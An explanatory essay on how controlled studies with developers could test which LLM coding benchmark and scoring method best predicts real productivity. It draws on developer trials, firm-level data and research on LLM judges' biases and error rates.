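# Can controlled studies with developers show which LLM evaluation task best predicts usefulness in programming?

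## What would show that an evaluation task predicts usefulness to developers?

Software developers use large language models (LLMs), which generate text and code from written instructions, to complete lines, write functions, fix reported bugs and carry out longer jobs. Companies and independent testers compare these models mainly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems with a procedure for marking the answers. It produces a score without any developer taking part, and that score serves as an automated proxy for developer utility. Developer utility is the change in a developer's results, such as time, quality or finished work, that comes from using one model instead of another or none.

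Proxies are attractive partly because models change so fast. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) counted eight upgrades within two families of Anthropic's Claude models between February and September 2026. Few organisations could run an experiment with developers for each one. But proxies are difficult to use when they disagree.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, published scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench, where a model uses a command line for jobs ranging from software engineering to system administration, Astra scored 56% and Sol 37%. On DeepSWE, where a model must write a sizeable change to a code repository from a brief description, Sol scored 72% and Astra 68%. Astra costs about 15% more per task. If a team has to choose between them, a developer who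 thinks its work resembles Terminal-Bench will still want Astra, while a colleague who thinks it resembles DeepSWE will want to keep the cheaper Sol.

Artificial Analysis also averages its benchmarks into an equally weighted index, which includes a third component made up of questions about repositories. Astra leads that index by 62 to 55, but this settles the team's argument only if the team accepts equal weights. On the two disputed benchmarks alone, Sol would lead if DeepSWE had more than about 83% of the weight, and nothing in the scores justifies that weighting or any other. In its *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, the firm cautions that a higher index score does not make an agent the best for every workflow, and it advises buyers to consider whether their work is more like repository questions, patching or terminal execution. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that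 a benchmark can measure how well a model resolves reported issues and still be weak evidence about migrations, build repair or long-running feature work.

This advice is sensible, but it assumes that the benchmark that most resembles the work also best predicts results at work. An experiment could test that assumption.

### Evaluation task and scoring method

Any benchmark score depends on the choice of evaluation task and scoring method. The evaluation task is the kind of problem the model receives, such as completing a line, writing a function, editing code, or resolving a reported issue. The scoring method is how a person or program marks the answers. People often fail to distinguish the two because a benchmark's name covers both.

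The most familiar scoring method is to run tests. In Epoch AI's implementation of *SWE-bench Verified*, a benchmark built from reported issues, the model investigates and modifies a repository, and the evaluators then run unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as it should) on the result. Tests are easy to repeat, but their quality depends on the people who wrote them. Ninety-three developers helped vet the SWE-bench Verified problems, with three reviewing each one, but Epoch AI still estimates that 5–10% contain errors.

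Some answers, such as an explanation of how a repository handles logins, cannot be tested by running them. For these, testers use an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares the outputs of other models. In the Artificial Analysis index, a judge checks each answer to the repository questions against a list of criteria, voting five times on each criterion, and the answer passes only if it meets them all.

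Preference signals are actions by users that suggest they like a model's output, such as accepting a suggestion, copying code from a chat or voting for one of two answers. In *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), programmers accepted 11.3% of the autocomplete suggestions they saw and copied code from 35.8% of the chat replies.

A fair comparison changes either the evaluation task or the scoring method, but not both. The benchmarks in the dispute over Astra and Sol have different tasks but fairly similar scoring methods. Terminal-Bench scores solutions with a test suite, and *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that DeepSWE uses tests that people wrote for its 113 problems. So the reversal probably has more to do with the problems than with the scoring.

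Benchmark makers sometimes change the problems and the marking at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* includes changes of this kind and changes to the marking alone. In July 2026, the firm kept its repository questions but changed the marking from a graded score to pass or fail. In November, it kept the 66 Terminal-Bench problems and updated the programs that check the answers. In October, however, it replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode, which has different problems and judges answers by whether a maintainer, the person responsible for a project's code, would merge the change. If FrontierCode predicted usefulness to developers better than DeepSWE, nobody could tell whether the problems or the marking made the difference until someone also marked DeepSWE answers by the maintainer's standard,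 or marked FrontierCode answers with tests alone.

### Why assign models at random?

To find out which score predicts usefulness, researchers first have to measure usefulness. Hua gives two reasons why observing developers who use different models is a poor way to do this. People who adopt a new model early may be more experienced than those who wait. Developers may also save their hardest tasks for the strongest model, which can make it look the least productive because harder tasks take longer and less often end in accepted code.

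A little arithmetic shows how bad this can get. Suppose model A saves ten minutes on every task compared with model B. Developers give A the tasks that would take two hours with B, and give B the tasks that take one hour. The records will show 110 minutes for A and 60 for B, so A appears to cost developers 50 minutes when it in fact saves them ten. In general, with time as the outcome:

observed difference = effect of the model + difference that would exist even if everyone used the same model

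In the example, the effect is −10 minutes and the second term is +60 minutes. More data of the same kind will not shrink the second term, because every new record has the same bias.

Random assignment removes it. If researchers randomly decide which developer gets which model, or which model handles which task, then experience, difficulty and all other factors, including unrecorded ones, will on average be equal across the arms (the conditions of the experiment). The second term is then zero apart from chance variation, which shrinks as the groups grow. Any difference beyond chance is due to the model. An experiment in which researchers randomly assign people or tasks to arms and measure the outcome is a controlled study.

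The same random assignment has to cover every arm of a study. Mozannar and colleagues randomly assigned most of their 243 participants to one of six models or to no model. They added a GPT-4o arm later, when that model came out. Participants in that arm were not part of the original random assignment, so differences between GPT-4o and the earlier models could partly reflect who signed up at the later date.

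### The decisive study

With random assignment in hand, the study that would settle the matter is simple to describe, though expensive to run.

1. Choose several models, including some that the two evaluation tasks rank in opposite order.
2. Score every model on both evaluation tasks, with the same scoring method and the same harness (the software around a model that supplies context and tools and shows its output).
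3. Assign the models to developers, or to their tasks, at random.
4. Measure developer utility for each model. The choice of outcome, whether hours, defects or finished work, is a problem of its own.
5. Compare the differences. When one model beats another by some margin on a score, see whether developers using it do better too, and by how much.

The invented figures below show the last step. Each row gives a model's difference from the same baseline model.

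| Model | Terminal score (points) | Issue-resolution score (points) | Minutes saved per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | +20 | −5 | −2 |
| C | +15 | +5 | +4 |
| D | +5 | +10 | +9 |

Here the issue-resolution score predicts the direction correctly every time and ranks the three models correctly. The terminal score ranks them in reverse order. If these were real results with little noise, a team doing this kind of work should use the issue-resolution score and ignore the terminal score.

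The property at stake is predictive validity: the degree to which differences between models on a score match differences in developer utility. A common summary is the squared correlation between the two columns of differences,

R² = Cov(ΔS, ΔU)² / (Var(ΔS) × Var(ΔU)),

where ΔS is the difference in score and ΔU the difference in utility. It runs from 0, when there is no linear relationship, to 1, when the points lie exactly on a line. In the table it is 0.98 for issue resolution. For the terminal score it is 0.94, which looks nearly as good until one remembers that squaring throws away the sign. A score that reliably points the wrong way earns a high R², so researchers need to report the slope as well. The slope also matters to anyone weighing a price. A team choosing between two equally cheap models only needs the direction, but a team deciding whether Astra is worth 15% more needs to know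 how many minutes a point of score buys.

Mozannar and colleagues carried out a version of these steps with models from 2023 and 2024. One of their benchmarks was HumanEval, in which models write short functions. In the chat arms, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher on it than the smaller CodeLlama-7b, and participants using the larger model finished tasks 22.8% faster (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 38.7). GPT-3.5 outscored CodeLlama-34b by 85%, but its participants were only 8.3% faster, with an interval that includes zero (−11.2 to 24.6). Participants using the higher-scoring model were faster in both comparisons, but the size of the score gap was a poor guide to how much faster. Preference signals were a worse guide to speed. Participants accepted 5% of CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete suggestions and 9% of CodeLlama-7b's, although the larger model was associated with shorter task times. The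 difference in acceptance could be due to chance (p = 0.19), but it doesn't support using acceptance as a proxy for speed.

That study used models chosen because their benchmark performance rose in clear steps, which is the right choice for testing whether benchmarks track productivity at all. It was not designed to choose between evaluation tasks, and two tasks whose scores both rise in the same steps will fit its results about equally well. Telling the tasks apart requires models that they rank differently, such as Astra and Sol.

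### Four claims that go by the name of validity

People who defend a benchmark often say it has been validated, but they may mean quite different things. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) separates four such claims. The paper, from Spotify, concerns companies that want to release changes to LLM products without running a user experiment each time, but its distinctions apply directly to programming.

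Output-level validity concerns whether a scoring method marks individual answers correctly. If an LLM judge and a maintainer agree often enough on whether a patch is fit to merge, the judge can replace the maintainer as a marker. But their agreement doesn't show that the evaluation task is relevant to developers' daily work. A judge that is right about most patches can also distort a comparison between models if its mistakes affect one model more than another.

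Cross-system validity concerns the ranking of whole models. Suppose a function-writing benchmark ranks ten models in the same order as developers do when they vote between pairs of answers. This is better evidence about the benchmark, but the votes still measure preference. That is a reason for caution, because Mozannar and colleagues found that the suggestions people accepted were a poor guide to how fast they worked.

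Unit-level validity concerns individual users within one experiment. Suppose researchers give half the developers model A and half model B, and record for each developer the share of generated code that passed tests and the time the work took. In its strict form, which Schultzberg takes from the clinical-trials literature, unit-level validity requires that the model affect time only through the share of code that passes. Among developers with the same share, time should not depend on which model they had. Testing this requires both measurements from the same person. A developer's acceptance of suggestions would qualify as the first measurement, but an ordinary benchmark score would not, because it is measured without developers.

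An evaluation task has trial-level validity if, across many replacements of one model by another, the change in score predicts the change in outcome. Hua compared these changes for six upgrades of Claude models. Each new model scored 5 to 18 points higher than the old one on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of issue resolution. The share of developers' pull requests (proposed code changes) merged within seven days fell in five of the six upgrades, but none of the six changes was statistically significant. Developers chose when to switch rather than being randomly assigned a model, so the changes in merge share cannot be credited to the models.

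Finding which evaluation task best predicts usefulness requires the trial-level claim, because the question is what happens to developers when the model changes, and only trial-level evidence links a change in score to a change in outcome. A single experiment can supply unit-level evidence, but this can't stand in for trial-level evidence, since Schultzberg proves that the two are logically independent. For example, the model might affect developers' time in every experiment only through the amount of passing code. In some experiments more passing code saves time, because it is short and clear, and in others it adds time, because someone has to read all of it. The unit-level condition then holds in each experiment, but we can't tell from a rise in passing code whether the next model will help. The trial-level condition can also hold without the unit-level one. Average gains in score and in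 finished work might match perfectly from one model to the next, even though the developers who received the most passing code were not the ones who finished more. Similarly, in medicine, a blood marker can correlate with survival among patients without predicting whether a drug that changes the marker will prolong life.

Trial-level evidence also requires more than one comparison between models. If the team in the Astra dispute assigned Astra and Sol to its developers at random and the Astra group finished more work, the team would know which model to buy but very little about whether Terminal-Bench predicts usefulness. One replacement gives one change in benchmark score and one change in work finished. Schultzberg points out that a single pair like this cannot separate a stable relationship from the peculiarities of that case. Even three replacements, as in the invented table, would fall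 into the right order by luck one time in six. The team would need several models to see the scatter, and how many is a statistical question. Those models must also resemble future ones. Schultzberg's strongest assumption in the paper is that past changes and the next one come from the same population. Otherwise, the relationship learned from the old models may not hold for the new one.

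## How should usefulness to developers be measured?

In the invented table, developer utility meant minutes saved per task. Researchers could instead count the tasks developers finish, the changes they merge or the software they release. They could also grade the code, check how easily someone else can modify it later, or ask developers how much a model helps. These measures can give different results for the same tool, sometimes even on whether it helps, so the choice of measure can determine which evaluation task appears to predict usefulness.

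### Asking developers

Asking developers is by far the cheapest option, and it works for any kind of job. But they have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without the tool, which they never see. In early 2025, METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested how well developers can make that estimate.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers working on open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use generative AI. When it was allowed, developers could use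 any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Developers typically recorded their screens, and they reported how long each task took, including any changes that reviewers asked for.

The trial's outcome was the percentage change in average time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

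Over 246 tasks, S was +19%, so developers took longer when they could use AI. METR (2026) gives the confidence interval as +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed more, by 34%, but by chance the AI arm had received slightly harder tasks. The researchers corrected for this with the forecasts developers made before anyone knew which tasks would allow AI.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%. The 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts consulted for the study were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

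The developers could tell long tasks from short ones: their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6 in both arms. But they misjudged how using AI changed the time they took. The screen recordings give some idea of why. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's generations, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

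The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and developers who knew their code very well. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their projects and the projects' size. They say their results are consistent with large speedups in new or unfamiliar code. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026, but its follow-up experiment gave only very weak evidence of how much. The gap between measured and believed speed also comes from the first trial alone, and it could be smaller with tools that save time more obviously.

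Later surveys have produced much bigger numbers. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The answers differ because people take on new tasks once AI makes those tasks faster. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, even though the project hardly needed one.

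METR finds these averages plausible but has several reasons to think they are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

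If developers overrate every model by 39 percentage points, their estimates will still put the models in the right order. But they will probably miss a difference of a few percent between two models, since they can miss a much larger error in their own estimates. After many hours of using AI on their own tasks, the developers in the trial had only lowered their estimate of its effect from 24% to 20%, when the measured effect was in the opposite direction.

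### Time, quality and later maintenance

Measuring time avoids this problem, but the results depend heavily on the tasks. In an experiment that Becker and colleagues discuss, Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a very basic web server in JavaScript and found a 56% speedup. Participants could see the tests, and the training data of language models probably contains many similar programs. Both experiments measured time per task, so much of the difference between +19% and −56% probably comes from the tasks and the people.

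Time is also becoming harder to measure. Some developers told METR that they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and could not easily say how long either job had taken. Researchers have to choose between measuring elapsed time and measuring the time a developer spends paying attention. Suppose one model runs unattended for 40 minutes and needs five minutes of a developer's attention, while another runs unattended for ten minutes and needs 15 minutes of attention. The second is better for an urgent repair because it finishes sooner, but the first is better for someone with plenty of other work because it takes less of their attention.

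Fixing the list of tasks in advance prevents AI from changing what counts as a task, but it also leaves out work that a developer would only attempt with a strong model. If a new model makes a previously hopeless migration possible, a trial with a fixed list may miss it.

A developer who finishes quickly may have done worse work. Becker and colleagues guarded against this by choosing projects with strict reviewers and counting the time developers spent on corrections. A study in a less demanding workplace would have to measure quality separately, and automated measures only approximate it. Test coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run, does not show whether the tests check the right things. CodeHealth, another automated measure, gives a file a score from 1 to 10, which falls when the file contains patterns known to make code hard to follow, such as deep nesting.

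In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) used both measures and a more direct one, which was to have another developer change the code. They ran the experiment mainly in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professionals. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application and submitted 76 solutions. People who already preferred AI assistants worked with one, and the rest worked without. In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

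Participants who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes to extend it, compared with 173 minutes for those who inherited code written without AI assistance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so the data are consistent with anything from halving the next developer's time to lengthening it by about a fifth. CodeHealth averaged 8.49 for the group that extended AI-assisted code and 8.44 for the other group, and median test coverage was 70% in both.

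Borg and colleagues calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They had 75, which gave them a chance of about 57%. The experiment found no sign that AI-assisted code is harder to maintain, but it was too small to rule out a moderate increase in difficulty. It also covered only one modification to a small application, and any harm from AI might build up over many modifications as developers lose track of how a system works.

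The first phase illustrates why a direct test is worthwhile. The two participants who added the most code with AI also had the highest CodeHealth scores. They added 10,788 and 3,094 lines to an application of about 2,500. Much of the larger addition was comments, tests and a library, but someone still has to maintain a program several times its original size, and a score averaged over files does not account for the amount of code.

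AI users in the first phase also finished 30.7% faster at the median, but this is weaker evidence than the second phase provides because they had chosen to use AI. Together, the two phases suggest a good design for comparing models. Researchers would assign the models at random in the first phase, then measure how long other developers take to build on the results. The drawback is that every finished task needs a second developer.

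### From lines of code to released software

Most companies already have records of lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes) and pull requests, so counting them doesn't require timing developers or relying on estimates. But AI can change how much work each line, commit or pull request represents.

In METR's trial, for example, developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour of work when they could use AI. They also took 19% longer, so they wrote very roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked (1.47 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 1.24). If the researchers had used lines per hour as their outcome, the same 16 developers would have appeared more productive with AI.

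Pull requests are harder to inflate because someone has to accept them. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. He and colleagues link an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The exact size of that effect is uncertain because the developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it.

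The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. But counting pull requests did not measure the changes in review or spending. The company's total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Monthly spending on one AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

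It is unclear how much the thinner review harmed the company. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, but He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites worse results from the analytics vendor Faros AI. In those data, which cover 22,000 developers, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output.

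If review limits how much code a company can use, gains should shrink between writing code and finishing the product. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tested this with records from about 700 firms, comparing changes at firms that had adopted AI with changes at firms that had not yet adopted it. After firms adopted coding agents, their developers produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. But they did not resolve significantly more issues or complete significantly more projects, and the estimates rule out a rise in output above 12%. The issues did not become larger either, judging by how long a statistical model predicted they would take. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions, so Chen and Stratton identify code review as the bottleneck.

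Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the same shrinkage as far as released software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They estimated the effect of AI by matching each developer who adopted it with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The figures below give the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

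| Measure | Demirer and colleagues: all AI tools combined | Chen and Stratton: coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 1.30 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times | 1.20 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 1.23 times |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 times | – |
| Issues and projects completed | – | no significant change |
| Releases | 1.3 times | – |

Chen and Stratton's figures are lower partly because they measured whole firms, including employees who made little use of AI, but the pattern is similar in both columns. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the measured improvement from AI is 180% when counting commits and 30% when counting releases. Release counts also don't show how much people use the software. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in app stores but no increase in how much people used new applications in their first three months.

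They explain the shrinkage with a model in which every stage of production combines code from the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing. Suppose AI multiplies the code that arrives at a stage by A, while human effort there stays the same. The stage's output then grows by a factor of

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the percentage by which output initially rises when incoming code rises by 1%, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If we set θ to 0.5 for illustration, 2.8 times as much code yields only 1.24 times as much output, and even unlimited code would yield 1.26 times as much.

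If one model multiplied the amount of code by 2.8 and another by 5, a researcher who counted lines would see a large difference between them, but the output of the next stage would differ by only about 1%. The formula also implies that the same gain increases releases more if it comes at a later stage. A benchmark in which models write functions might therefore predict commits well, while one in which they review code might better predict releases. None of these studies compared benchmarks, so this is a conjecture, but a controlled study could test it.

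Releases are also a flawed outcome measure. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and their data exclude software that companies build for internal use. Quartz (2026) pointed out that code written today may ship weeks or months later, so delay could explain part of the gap. Many developers also never publish a release of their own. If an experiment assigned models for a month, there would be few releases in any arm, and most would reflect work begun before the experiment started.

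### Choosing the outcome before the results

Suppose model A saves a developer 20 minutes per task but adds 15 minutes to a reviewer's work, while model B saves the developer 12 minutes and adds no review time. A saves the developer more time, but B saves the team more, at 12 minutes per task compared with five. If A scores higher on a function-writing benchmark and B scores higher on an issue-resolution benchmark, the first benchmark identifies the better model only when usefulness is measured by developer time, and the second only when it is measured by team time. More data will not resolve the disagreement, because each result is correct for a different outcome.

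Chance makes the problem worse. If two evaluation tasks predict usefulness equally well and a study records six independent outcomes, each task has an even chance of looking like the better predictor on any one outcome. The probability that a given task looks better on at least one is 1 − (1/2)⁶, or about 98%. Real outcomes are correlated, which lowers the figure, but supporters of either task would still have a good chance of finding an outcome that favors it.

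Researchers should name one main outcome before they see any data, preferably in a public plan. Borg and colleagues published such a plan, but it listed four equally important outcomes. That was reasonable for their broad question of whether AI assistance affects maintainability. A study that compares evaluation tasks needs a single outcome to determine which one predicts usefulness best, and a measurement rule that specifies whose time counts and when a programming task is finished.

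For a team choosing a model for everyday work, the best main outcome is probably total human time, including reviewers' time, on tasks that developers list before researchers assign the models. It is close to what the team pays for, and nobody can improve it by writing longer code or splitting up pull requests. It misses maintenance work that appears months later and projects that only a better model would make possible. A company with more finished code than it can review might reasonably measure releases instead and accept a longer study. Whichever main outcome researchers choose, they can also report the others, but if an evaluation task is the best predictor only for one of those, they should test it again in a new study before anyone uses it to choose models.

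## What does an LLM judge's score establish?

An LLM judge can rate an answer in seconds, whereas measuring total human time takes many hours of developers' work. Testers often use the judge's score as a substitute for people's opinions of an answer. The evidence supports this use much better than it supports treating the score as a sign of how much a model will help developers.

### From prompt to score

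A judge's prompt contains the programming problem, one or more answers, and a rubric listing the criteria a good answer should meet. In pointwise judging, the judge rates one answer at a time, and in pairwise judging, it picks the better of two. Testers also choose the form of the verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, and varies whether the judge writes a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all. A judge can also assess all the criteria at once or one at a time.

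*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) provides a well-documented example of an LLM judge. The benchmark has 1,800 code-completion tasks in six programming languages. In each task, a model fills a gap in code, given the code before it and sometimes the code after it. The researchers chose the kinds of task by studying more than a billion interactions between developers and completion tools. They then had language models write the tasks so that the benchmark would contain no user's private code.

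The scoring goes as follows:

1. Nine models each complete every task five times.
2. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each completion without being told which model wrote it.
3. It rates the completion from 0 to 5 for relevance to the surrounding code, and from 0 to 5 for helpfulness in advancing the task.
4. The researchers add the two ratings and average the totals, which gives each model a score from 0 to 10.

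Before the judge was used, its prompt was tuned on 10,000 completions from real use, with a record of whether the user had accepted, edited or rejected each one. The final prompt kept the criteria that best separated these three groups.

To check the judge against people, they then had three annotators independently score 450 completions and compared the average of their scores with the judge's. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rank orders and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, was 0.81. It was lowest for C# (0.74) and highest for Python (0.87).

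In 50 of the 450 cases, the judge and the annotators differed by more than two points. The judge's score was too high in 31 of these, and in 19 of the 31 it had missed a logical error, such as a loop that stops one step early. In the other 12, the model had added code that nobody asked for, which the judge rewarded and the annotators penalised. Most of the scores that were too low were for documentation, where the judge marked down short but accurate comments for leaving out optional parts.

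### What the annotators could not check

A correlation of 0.81 is good evidence that the judge can stand in for these annotators in rating completions. Schultzberg would call this output-level validity. But the annotators only read the completions and didn't have to use them in their work. Suppose they deduct two points for a loop that stops early and two points for an incomplete comment. The loop might take a developer an hour to debug, while the comment might cause no delay. A judge that reproduced both deductions perfectly would agree with the annotators but still be a poor guide to how much time a developer would lose to each error.

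Tuning the prompt on users' decisions doesn't fill this gap, because acceptance poorly predicted speed in the study by Mozannar and colleagues.

DevBench's results depend heavily on the scoring method. DevBench also ran hidden tests on the completions, so the two columns below come from the same evaluation tasks.

| Model | Completions that passed the tests | Judge's score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 6.11 |
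| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 7.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 6.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.8% | 9.13 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 32.1% | 9.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 27.1% | 6.07 |

GPT-5.5 ranked first on the tests, but the judge scored it three points below Mistral Medium 3.5 and almost level with the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. Across all nine models, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is only 0.45.

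Kumarappan and colleagues expected some divergence, since a completion can fail a hidden test and still be useful in context. They're right that tests can be too strict. A developer may be happy to take ten lines of code and correct one character. But the judge may also have overrated code that looked right, which was its most common large error in the check against annotators. Deciding between these explanations would require measuring what developers do with the completions.

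Mistral's C# result looks like a fault. It passed none of the tests, but the judge gave its completions 9.26. Their measured similarity to the reference solutions was 0.00, although even unsuccessful completions in the same language usually share some words and symbols with the reference. If Mistral's output was at fault, the judge missed a failure across 300 tasks. The fault could instead be in the processing before the tests, in which case the tests did not measure Mistral's C# fairly. The judge and the tests still disagree when C# is excluded, with GPT-5.5 passing about 45% on the other five languages and Mistral about 39%.

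Human ratings can be unreliable even as a record of opinion. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have been too quick to accept agreement with raters as proof that a judge works. It examines three papers that tested judges against the same human ratings of news summaries. For the criterion "fluency", one paper gave the judge the raters' definition, another wrote its own, and the third gave none. "Helpfulness" in programming is at least as open to interpretation. A beginner might want every step explained, while an expert might want only the changed line.

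### Known biases

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) lists four weaknesses that earlier work had found in LLM judges. Judges tend to favour the answer presented first, longer answers, and their own answers, and they have trouble assessing answers that require mathematics or reasoning.

Irrelevant details in the prompt can also change a verdict. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave judges pairs of answers to code-writing, code-repair and test-writing tasks. One answer in each pair was known to be better, and the study changed only how the prompt presented them. When the prompt hinted that one answer was better, for instance by calling it a refined version, judges became more accurate if the hint was correct and much less accurate if it was wrong. Distracting text reduced one GPT-based judge's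 accuracy on the test-writing pairs from 77% to 63%. Some of these effects were large enough to change the ranking of models.

Judges are worse at predicting developers' own choices than at judging those pairs, which had a known right answer. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on about 500 choices that users had made between two outputs in each of three settings (completion, chat and code editing). Guessing would be right half the time. The best judge was right 68% of the time for completions, 67% for chat and 56% for edits, excluding every pair on which the judge changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. For Claude Sonnet 4, the best judge of completions, accuracy was 68% without those pairs and 56% overall.

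Some of the shortfall comes from developers, who don't all want the same thing. When human annotators tried to predict the users' choices on 30 examples from each setting, their majority vote was right between 67% and 83% of the time. The judges were also models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But their errors were partly systematic. In chat, judges gave too much weight to explanation, while users cared more about whether a solution fitted their problem. In completions and edits, judges gave too little weight to clear, explicit code.

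Testers can remove some of these biases. In pairwise judging, they can show each pair in both orders, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. Kumarappan and colleagues avoided order effects by having the judge rate one completion at a time. They also hid the models' names and chose a judge from a company whose models they weren't testing. A bias towards code that looks right is much harder to remove, because the code itself misleads the judge.

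### How a judge can reverse a ranking

An LLM judge can rank the worse model higher if it passes a larger share of that model's bad answers. Suppose 60% of model A's answers are good, compared with 55% of model B's, and the judge passes 90% of the good answers from each. A's bad answers tend to crash, so the judge passes only 10% of them. B's bad answers are tidy code with a subtle logical error, and the judge passes 40% of them. Overall, the judge passes 58% of A's answers and 67.5% of B's.

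| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers that pass | 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.540 | 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.495 |
| Bad answers that pass | 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.040 | 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.180 |
| Judged score | 0.580 | 0.675 |

A is better by 5 percentage points, and the judge puts B ahead by 9.5.

Now suppose the judge passes 10% of bad answers from both models. A still scores 0.58, but B's score falls to 0.54. A is ahead again, by 4 points instead of 5. Schultzberg gives the general rule for a judge that is equally accurate on both models:

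judged gap = (share of good answers passed − share of bad answers passed) × true gap

In this case, that is (0.90 − 0.10) × 5 = 4 points. The judge shrinks the gap but keeps its direction, as long as it passes good answers more often than bad ones. The reversal can also happen with a smaller difference than 10% against 40%. With A's figures fixed, B takes the lead once the judge passes more than about 19% of B's bad answers.

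When two systems are close in quality, a small difference in how accurately the judge scores each one can reverse their ranking. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a new version is truly 2 points better than the old one, but the judge marks its good answers as good 3 points less often. The new version therefore scores a quarter of a point lower than the old one.

Adding more tasks makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. With 1,000 tasks, the judged gap between A and B has a standard error of about 2 points, so B's lead of 9.5 points would already look convincing. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error falls below 1 point.

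An ordinary check against human labels could miss the problem. In this example, the judge is right about 90% of A's answers and 76.5% of B's, so it would agree with a perfect human marker 83% of the time on a set with equal numbers of answers from each. A tester who saw only the 83% might well approve the judge. Kumarappan and colleagues report their judge's agreement with people for each programming language, but comparing models requires the judge's error rates for each model.

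If testers know those rates, they can undo the distortion:

true share = (judged score − share of bad answers passed) ÷ (share of good answers passed − share of bad answers passed)

For B, (0.675 − 0.40) ÷ (0.90 − 0.40) gives the correct score, 0.55. But estimating the rates takes a lot of labelling. If people checked 100 of B's bad answers to estimate the 40% rate, the uncertainty in that figure alone would give B's corrected score a standard error of about 4 points, almost as large as the gap between the models.

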